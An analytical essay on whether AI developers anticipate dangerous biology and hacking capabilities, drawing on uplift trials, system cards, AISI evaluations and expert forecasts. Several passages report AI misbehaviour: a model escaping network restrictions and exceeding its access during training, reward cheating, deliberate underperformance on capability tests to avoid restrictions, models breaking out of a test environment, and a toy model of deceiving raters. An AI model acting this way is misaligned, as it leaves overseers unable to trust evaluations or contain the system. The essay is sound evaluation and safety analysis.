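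The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models did so, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal, so the result gives no reason to think that the models made people less likely to succeed.

The trial is also weak evidence that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

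The other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. Models seem to have been most useful for getting started and for making progress on work that most participants never finished.

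After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined evidence from all five tasks. It estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from a fall of about a quarter to more than two and a half times the original chance, though the statistical model gave an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For completing all three core tasks, it gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in the sequence would overstate the estimated effect.

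Many of the models in this trial belonged to the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, where novices' VCT scores rose more than fivefold. The participants and tasks differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a large gain in answering questions can come with a much smaller gain in lab work.

One partial explanation is that laboratory work needs practical skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. But more than half the internet group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult because it needs such skills. People had much more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. At least some of the failures came from the models' errors, and a newer model might make fewer of them.

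Another possible reason is how the participants used the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph of the cells might have helped a model find the problem. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. If so, more time with the same model would not help much.

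No comparable trial with newer models appears to have been published. Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The 2025 result could underestimate what people can do with current models, particularly if those models make fewer mistakes in designing DNA. But nobody can calculate the size of any improvement from VCT scores, because the relationship between those scores and what people can do with the models is unknown.

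### What general competence brings with it

The claim that dangerous knowledge comes with general competence is well supported for answering questions, if it means that ordinary training produces both. The filtering results show that a developer can deliberately separate the two. For planning, the claim is plausible when the user is an expert and doubtful when the user is a novice. It does not cover success in the laboratory, which also depends on equipment, materials and skill. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project, so even completing the core sequence would not show that someone could do the whole thing alone.

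This affects how we should read "capability" in the earlier formula for expected harm. A developer could be nearly certain from VCT results that its model can answer hard virology questions and still have very little idea whether the model would help anyone make a virus. Testing that requires a trial with people.

The trials have also concentrated on novices, who lack both knowledge and practice. An experienced laboratory scientist from another field has the practice and may lack only the specialist knowledge that models now have. That person could find it much easier than a novice to turn a good answer into a successful experiment, but neither the laboratory trial nor the planning trial included anyone with that background.

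## What developers' records show about aims and tests

A model trained on broad scientific text may learn dangerous biology without its developer deciding to teach it. In cybersecurity, companies have made clearer statements about what they meant to teach their models. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model with unusual skill at hacking. OpenAI said it had trained its model directly to find security flaws, while Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained its model for these skills. Both companies also published test results, so we can ask how much a developer's aims matter once it has tested the model.

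### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The biggest change was in writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is an attack that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent, such as taking control of the computer. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, was good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely succeeded in exploiting them. Starting from vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when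 Anthropic repeated the experiment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the test behind that number used only the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, without the layers of defence that surround it in the real browser. Nearly every successful attempt also relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still did better than older models after Anthropic removed those two, and overall it could exploit four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

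The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any challenge at that level. AISI also set the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

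Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so that they could use it to secure important software. Anthropic says that its safety policy did not require this restriction, and that it chose it because of what the model had done in testing. So by its own account, Anthropic had tested the capability before release but had not targeted it.

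### What "did not explicitly train" leaves open

Anthropic's statement is about its aims, so it could be true even if the training included a lot that taught hacking. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing vulnerabilities and exploiting them. A programmer repairing a bug often has to work out what happens when somebody triggers it, which an attacker also needs to know.

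Carlini and colleagues can rule out the simplest explanation, that the model was repeating attacks it had read about. They had it search for undiscovered vulnerabilities, and it found many, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. No document in the training data could have described these bugs, but the model could still have learned from the data how to look for them.

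"Explicitly" is also vague. Anthropic's statement seems to rule out a programme of rewarding the model for working exploits, but it is less clear whether it rules out exercises in finding or fixing vulnerabilities, which would have taught much of the same skill. In the system card's section on training data, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It says the model then had substantial further training to make it an assistant with the right values. The section doesn't name any subjects or tasks, so it doesn't show whether the training included such exercises.

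Anthropic may have trained the model directly on hacking. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can score each attempt, and in hacking, a standard tool can confirm whether a model has found a real memory error. When Anthropic used this tool to check 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported in Firefox, all of them were real. There is plenty of software to practise on, and a company that already tests its models for hacking could turn those tests into training tasks with little extra work. We would also expect a sudden improvement in one skill if a company had started training for it.

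All of this evidence is circumstantial, and a sudden improvement can have other causes. An exploit takes many steps and usually fails if any one of them fails. If it takes 20 independent steps, raising the model's reliability on each step from 77% to 97% would raise its success rate from about 0.5% to 54%. Schaeffer and colleagues described this effect for arithmetic, and general gains in programming could produce it in exploits with no special training in security.

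Anthropic says that it intentionally avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and that the model still came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities. But it remained well behind at exploiting them. General progress therefore seems to bring much of the skill of finding vulnerabilities, while exploiting them may take something more, possibly targeted training. The two models probably differ in other ways too, though.

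### Rewards that nobody intended

A third possibility is that Anthropic's statement about its aims is true and the model still practised hacking during training. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning. In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around its network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task. In about 0.2% of episodes, the monitoring software flagged it for gaining more access within its environment than it was supposed to have.

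If the shortcuts earned a reward, training would have unintentionally made hacking more likely. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a hypothetical run of 100 million episodes would include 10,000 successful escapes.

It is hard to say how much the model learned from what it did during training. The technique it used there matched one it used when a tester asked it to break out of a closed environment, so it may have been repeating a single trick. Repeating one trick would make a model more willing to break rules without making it much better at hacking.

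Anthropic did not fully know what it was rewarding. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by the spring the company was producing reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to these tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Some of the flagged tasks were broken, and others let a model earn rewards by cheating. In February it had discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after noticing signs of cheating, such as comments addressed to a reviewer in tasks that had never mentioned one.

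This limits what we can conclude from Anthropic's statement, though it doesn't show that faulty tasks taught the model to write exploits. People at the company may know very well what they wanted the model to learn and still not know everything that its rewards encouraged.

### A model trained to find vulnerabilities

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work, two months before Mythos Preview. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it the first model that OpenAI has "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". So OpenAI targeted at least part of the capability, though the statement does not mention writing exploits.

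The results for GPT-5.3-Codex suggest that a developer's aims are not a good guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI aimed to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities, but the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports its clearest gain in simulated attacks on networks. It completed 80% of 15 scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. On a test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%. On professional capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI found no material change in the model's best performance. The launch announcement does report an improvement on such challenges, from 67.4% to 77.6%, perhaps because OpenAI counted repeated attempts differently.

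Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation. The model solved 72% of them on average, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model. GPT-5.3-Codex therefore did slightly worse than two models without its security training on the outside test closest to what that training was for. The comparison is rough, because Irregular ran the older models with different software and the challenges mix finding flaws with exploiting them.

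The company that says it targeted hacking skill reported modest gains, while the company that says it did not target it reported large ones. Someone who knew only what the developers had aimed for could therefore have guessed wrongly about which model was more dangerous. This doesn't show that targeted training is ineffective, because there are only two models and they differ in size, data and much else.

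### Whether aims changed the safeguards

ITPro reports that Anthropic also experimented with ways to selectively reduce hacking capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, the first model it released after Mythos Preview. The company still gave Opus 4.7 new safeguards against dangerous requests.

| Model | What the developer says it aimed for | Protection against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Skill at finding vulnerabilities | Available to paying users, with training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, and identity checks for frequent high-risk use |
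| Claude Mythos Preview | No explicit training for its hacking skills | Available only to selected partners, with monitoring but no automatic blocking |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Less skill at hacking | Software that detects and blocks prohibited or high-risk requests |

All three models have safeguards against hacking, even though their developers had nearly opposite aims. The model that performed best in tests got the tightest limits on access, although its developer says it was not trained for hacking. OpenAI had acted similarly with GPT-5.2-Codex, before it trained any model directly to find vulnerabilities. It said the model had not reached its "High" level of hacking capability, but that it had added safeguards anyway because the capability had increased.

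A developer's aims therefore seem to matter little for safeguards, as the earlier argument suggested, but they matter more for predicting what other companies' models will be able to do. If general improvement in programming is enough to produce a model like Mythos Preview, any company that builds a sufficiently good programming model will also get one that is strong at hacking, even if it doesn't want to. If such a model needs targeted training, companies can choose not to provide it, and others could perhaps reach the same level of hacking with weaker general models by training on hacking alone. That is a good reason to care how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

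### Safeguards without certainty

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without concluding that it met this definition. OpenAI explains its reasoning roughly as follows:

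1. Past cyberattacks that did severe harm all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and performing consistently.
2. OpenAI has a test associated with each skill, and a threshold for each test.
3. A model that misses any of the thresholds probably isn't High. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, was not consistent enough.
4. A model that passes all three might still not be High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks, for example, have no defenders who might notice the intruder.
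5. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was High, and applied the safeguards.

Before this, low scores had given OpenAI a form of inability argument. Once a model passed every test, that argument no longer worked, and OpenAI had no harder test to show whether the model was dangerous. Its rule in that situation was to add safeguards instead of waiting for proof. Such a rule lets developers protect people from a capability they have not confirmed.

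The precaution may have been unnecessary. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The precaution also has a drawback, since OpenAI may send risky-looking requests to a weaker model, and security researchers whose work triggers this have to apply for full access.

A company may leave out this uncertainty when it describes its decision to the public. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex describes the "high" cybersecurity classification as a precaution, but Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which sounds like a measured result. A count of dangerous models based on such statements would include some that may not be dangerous.

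Companies make similar decisions about biology, where test results can conflict. OpenAI also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models. Every model that OpenAI tested scored below the median expert on a set of questions about correcting mistakes in published laboratory methods, but above the median expert on a set about failed virology experiments.

Anthropic judged, with "substantial uncertainty", that the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical or biological weapons would remain low even if everyone could use Mythos Preview. Here uncertainty qualified a judgement that the risk was low, whereas in the other case it was a reason to add safeguards. We therefore learn little from a developer's report that it is uncertain unless we also know what the developer does by default when its tests are inconclusive.

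Some test results may be wrong because the model is not trying. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on tests of its abilities in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned that a poor result would help it avoid restrictions on its use. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which guards against one version of this problem but doesn't help if the model gives a wrong answer on purpose.

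### Tests that a model has outgrown

A model can also become too good for a test to measure the limits of its ability. Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 of them, ten times each, and it succeeded every time.

A simple formula that researchers often use for test scores shows how much a perfect score can hide. It gives the chance that a model with ability *a* completes a task of difficulty *d*:

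P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Two hypothetical models with abilities of 5 and 8 would succeed 99.3% and 99.97% of the time on tasks of difficulty 0. In 350 attempts, the weaker model would be expected to fail about twice and the stronger one probably not at all, so the test can barely distinguish them. On tasks of difficulty 7, the weaker model would succeed 12% of the time and the stronger one 73%.

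Anthropic had this problem with its real models. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that when the company released Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Two harder tests appeared over the following weeks. The table compares results from those two tests with results from CyberGym, an older test that only requires a model to reproduce a known bug.

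| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known bug | 67% | 83% |
| ExploitGym: write a working exploit for a known bug | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench: use a known bug to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The newer model scores about a quarter higher than its predecessor on CyberGym, but it succeeds ten times as often on ExploitGym. CyberGym, the older test, also measures an easier skill, so its ceiling doesn't explain the whole difference. A developer that relied on CyberGym would still have seen steady progress and missed a large change in what an attacker could do with the model.

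Some outsiders were also misled into thinking that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines why. On many of the tests they compared, scores were close to the maximum. Some evaluations had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. In its first report, AISI said that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated network, modelled on industrial equipment. According to Epoch AI, AISI has since reported that the version Anthropic released in April completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A test result can be out of date by the time of release because the developer has continued to train the model.

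A test that is too hard has a similar problem, because a model can improve a great deal before it completes a single task. GPT-5.3-Codex scored zero on CyScenarioBench, and Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview's score as 29.2%. No one could have told from the zero alone how close GPT-5.3-Codex was to completing its first task.

Cybench can no longer show how dangerous the strongest models are, so a developer that ran only that test would know little more about the danger than one that ran none. Anthropic avoided this mistake because it knew that its older tests were no longer informative. Its researchers had the model attack real software instead, which has no maximum score. These attacks showed that the model was dangerous, but not precisely how dangerous. They were also slow and expensive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000, and people still had to check the most serious findings.

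Even a suitable test does not make a capability safe. According to Anthropic, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Ignorance of a capability cannot fully explain harm caused by the testing itself.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders with access to a model can check claims about what it can do. AISI's results and the newer tests support Anthropic's claim of a large advance in writing exploits. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Epoch AI found a large rise in the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations after Mythos Preview appeared, with the number in May 262% above the 2025 level. But spending on finding vulnerabilities had also risen sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview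 found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms when it examined curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned.

Many of Anthropic's individual findings were impossible to check at first, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had not yet been fixed when it announced the model, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published a hash of some of the documents describing them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. When Anthropic releases the documents, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

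Claims about training are much harder to check. To find out whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview for hacking, an outsider would need to see the model's training tasks and how often it earned rewards for breaking rules. To find out whether those tasks mattered, somebody would have to train a similar model without them. A company could publish a hash of its list of training tasks so that it couldn't quietly change the list later, but this wouldn't show that the list was complete or what the task writers intended.

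A company could also let external reviewers examine its training tasks for hacking in confidence. Anthropic did something similar with its claim that human research, rather than help from AI, produced the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview's general abilities. It bases this claim on interviews with the people involved, and admits that this is the evidence it is least able to support in public, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

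Until that happens, we have to rely on companies that can benefit from how they explain a skill's origin. A company that says a dangerous skill appeared unintentionally avoids being accused of building a hacking tool, and makes its general methods look powerful. It may also have the legal incentive discussed earlier. A company that says it trained for the skill appears in control of its technology, and has something to sell to people who defend computer systems. OpenAI made its statement about GPT-5.3-Codex in a product launch that also offered $10 million in credits for security work.

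These incentives are a reason to give more weight to admissions that a company could more easily have left out, though they don't show that either company's statement is false. One such admission is OpenAI's statement that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex was High. Another is Anthropic's statement that its automated monitors had flagged some faulty training tasks and that its human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

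## Whether the capabilities were anticipated

Researchers, companies and a government institute have recorded forecasts about AI models' skill at biology and hacking, and results are now available for several of them.

A forecast can be partly right. Suppose an engineer at the publisher predicts that its models will manage school chemistry within five years, and a week later the current model passes a university chemistry exam. She was right about the kind of capability but expected it later and at a lower level. She did not anticipate it in the sense used here, which requires expecting about the right level. The date isn't part of that definition, but it matters in practice, because safeguards that the publisher plans to finish in five years would come too late.

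### Matching the virologists

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

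Most survey participants expected that no AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) until after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The question specified the kind of capability and its level, so participants only had to estimate the date, and most were wrong by at least five years. Some may have made their forecasts after a model had already reached that level, since GPT-4.5 Preview, released in February 2025, scored higher on VCT than the average expert.

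The survey also asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if models matched the top team in early 2026. Experts gave both numbers in the same survey, the second in answer to a hypothetical question, so the difference doesn't show that they raised their estimate after seeing o3's result.

An expert who stood by that answer should have revised her estimate to about 1.5% once o3 met the condition. But she might also have reasoned that if the test was so much easier for models than she had thought, passing it was a weaker sign of danger.

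A later survey found no sign that experts in general had raised their estimates to 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, at least four months after o3 had reached the threshold. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage with fewer deaths. The comparison is only suggestive, because the mix of people was different and some of them may not have known about o3's result.

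### Expecting too much in the laboratory

The main purpose of the later survey was to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, in which novices tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. The table shows the median forecasts for how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| Who made the forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
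| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time most forecasters overestimated the result. The virologists were furthest from it, although they knew the most about the work, and the superforecasters were closest. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a real revision in response to evidence, unlike the 1.5% in the first survey.

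Experts have both underestimated and overestimated AI. One group expected models to take much longer than they did to answer virology questions well, while another expected models to help novices in the laboratory more than they did. Someone can anticipate one of these capabilities and be wrong about the other, even though both might be called "biology".

The forecasters also made predictions that nobody has tested yet. If researchers repeated the trial with newer models, the median forecast was that 7% of the people using them would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues also asked how high the risk of an outbreak would be if a repeat found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate rose to 0.7%.

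### An advance warning from OpenAI

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology under its Preparedness Framework. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. The company said o3 was still below that level. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and as a precaution treated it as a High model.

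This is the clearest case here of a developer anticipating a dangerous capability. OpenAI named the kind of capability and defined its level, but it did not say when a model would reach that level or which model it would be, so Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) made the warning sound more precise than it was.

The forecast was also easy to get right. OpenAI said it evaluated models during training to get early readings of their capabilities, and it may already have had such readings for ChatGPT agent a month before the release. If so, the forecast was partly a report of measurements. OpenAI also treats a model as High when it cannot rule that level out, so the forecast could come true without anyone establishing that the model could help a novice make a weapon.

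The warning was still useful, because OpenAI acted on it. The company had already put early versions of its biology safeguards into o3 and other models it considered below the threshold, and it used them to find problems with its human review procedures. Anthropic had similarly introduced new precautions with Claude 4 a month earlier. Judging by the survey's median forecast, there was little reason for either company to hurry.

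### Faster than the trend

In cybersecurity, the best-documented expectations come from AISI, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then finds the length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, such as 80%. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

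AISI then fits a curve to the results of the best models over time:

L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here L₀ is the task length at the start, L is the length after t months, and d is the number of months the length takes to double. AISI estimated d at about eight months in November 2025 and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. If models can complete one-hour tasks today, the first estimate implies 2.8-hour tasks in a year, and the second implies 5.9-hour tasks.

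In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded both doubling rate trends". Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI could not say precisely how far above the trend the models were, because it had no harder tasks in the set. It also could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

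AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time and said that readers should not treat the report as a forecast. The later post gives a similar warning about the fitted curve, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. But AISI tracks the rate partly to help governments prepare, and anyone who planned on either curve continuing would have expected less capable models than those that arrived.

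AISI had checked whether the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The curve was therefore a fairly stable description of past models, but this check could not show that the next ones would follow it.

Later in the year, AISI did make a prediction about Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had failed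 every time.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. The result may therefore make AISI's prediction look worse than it was. AISI had clearly foreseen this kind of capability, since it built the network to measure it. Even allowing for the mistake, AISI was probably wrong about when models would have it.

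### Predicting from the training signal

Unlike these forecasts, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives a general rule of thumb for which capabilities to expect. His rule is that if a capability would lower a model's training loss, it is likely to appear eventually, even if current models show little of it.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training data. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln(*p*), which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* falls. Loss tends to fall predictably as developers add data and parameters. Steinhardt proposes asking what a model would have to learn for the loss to fall further.

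Arithmetic is an example, because the training data contains sums and a model that can add will predict their answers better. In-context learning is another, because it helps a model predict glossaries, verb tables and other pages that follow a pattern. Steinhardt finds that his rule accounts less clearly for step-by-step reasoning, which helps only large models and makes small ones worse. These examples all came before the rule, so they support it less than a successful prediction would.

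A capability can lower the loss only if it makes something in the training data easier to predict. The rule therefore gives no reason to expect a capability that was "not trained for" in the data sense. When the rule does predict a dangerous capability, it is because the training data contains material that teaches it, so developers could have anticipated the capability even if they never aimed at it.

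In practice the rule produces far too many candidate skills. An engineer who applied it to the publisher's catalogue would predict some skill at chemistry, but also at gardening, animal care and every other subject in the books, and would still have to decide which to test.

Predicting a model's overall loss also gives little indication of when a capability will appear. Suppose that one token in 10,000 in the publisher's training data depends on working out some chemistry, and that learning chemistry raises the model's probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The loss on each of those tokens falls by about 2.2, but the average loss over all the data falls by only about 0.0002. The publisher could therefore predict the overall loss very accurately without knowing when the model would learn chemistry.

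Steinhardt gives another reason why a capability that people expect may still appear suddenly. Suppose human raters score a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices the deception, and it gets 1 if somebody does. If the model escapes notice with probability *p*, deception earns more on average when:

6.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 6

This is true only when *p* is above about 0.91. In this simplified case, a model would go from never trying to deceive the raters to always trying as its chance of success rose from 90% to 92%, so someone watching for a gradual rise in deception would get no warning. Steinhardt adds that the real change would be smoother, because deception is more likely to succeed on some questions than on others. He also accepts that his rule can fail, since the loss may stop falling before a capability appears, or a model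 may lower the loss by learning something else.

Steinhardt also predicted, in *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023), that language models in 2030 would probably be better than humans at hacking. He expected hacking to improve along with general coding skill, and he thought models could search large bodies of code for flaws more thoroughly than people can. He was right about the kind of capability, and his first reason resembles the explanation Anthropic later gave for Mythos Preview's skills.

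The level and date are harder to judge. Steinhardt did not say what test would show that a model was better than humans at hacking. He described the models of 2030 and did not predict when the first such model would appear. Strong results in 2026 therefore do not contradict him, although anyone who had taken 2030 as the deadline for better defences would have been late.

*What will GPT-2030 look like?* recommends extrapolating from measured rates of progress, because people who rely on intuition tend to underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. AISI's trend was such an extrapolation, but Mythos Preview exceeded it. Extrapolating may still be better than guessing, but few forecasts here are precise enough to compare the two methods.

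### Whose surprise counts

The developer reading is about what developers expected, so an outsider's surprise is only indirect evidence for it. Developers know more about the training data and can test a model before it is finished. The virologists' mistake does not show that OpenAI was surprised by o3, and the break in AISI's trend does not show that Anthropic was surprised by Mythos Preview. OpenAI's warning does not show what the company expected of o3 either, because the warning came two months after o3 had matched the virologists. To find out what either company expected, we would need forecasts that its staff wrote before they had any results.

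Outside experts' surprise also matters, because some defences do not depend on the developer. In the first biology survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Such laws take time to pass, and officials whose advisers expect a capability after 2030 may not start work on them until it has arrived.

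The public's surprise is the weakest evidence about what developers anticipated. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports the British prime minister's view that the most advanced models were improving much faster than anyone had expected. This may be true of politicians and voters, but nobody can check that it is true of everyone, and some people had given warnings. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the UK and four allies said that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

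## How the argument changes

The argument for concern usually mixes claims about AI models with claims about the people who build them. On the developer reading, we can restate it so that records or experiments could support or undermine every premise:

1. Developers train general-purpose models on data and rewards that teach many capabilities, including dangerous ones that nobody chose individually.
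2. Developers do not reliably anticipate which dangerous capabilities a new model will have, or at what level.
3. Their tests sometimes miss a dangerous capability that the model has.
4. Developers who don't know about a capability choose weaker safeguards than they would if they knew.
5. Therefore developers will sometimes release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
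|---|---|---|
| Training teaches dangerous capabilities | Audits of the data, or experiments that remove material and retrain the model | Models trained on broad data that lack the capability in careful tests |
| Developers do not reliably anticipate them | Forecasts that developers wrote before testing, compared with the results | A long record of accurate forecasts |
| Tests sometimes miss them | Later tests that reveal more in the same model | Outside testers who repeatedly find nothing new |
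| Ignorance weakens safeguards | Safeguards that a developer tightened after learning of a capability | Developers who apply the same safeguards whatever their tests show |

The premise about anticipation is the hardest to document, because companies rarely publish what their staff expected. The premise about tests is easier to document. For example, PaLM translated into Bengali much better when researchers reworded the prompt, so earlier tests had underestimated its ability.

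Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it saw in testing, which fits the premise that developers add safeguards once they know of a danger. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex fits less well, because the company added safeguards without having confirmed the danger. If every developer did that, not knowing whether a model is dangerous would lead to less harm.

None of the premises depends on what developers intended. The argument applies as well to a company that set out to build a hacking tool and misjudged how good it was as to one that never thought about hacking.

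### What the restated argument gains and loses

People who think language models never go beyond their training data can accept all these premises, and so can people who think every capability improves smoothly with scale. Supporters of the argument now have to show only that developers missed something, which is much easier to check than whether a huge collection of text lacked something or whether a jump in test scores was more than an effect of the scoring.

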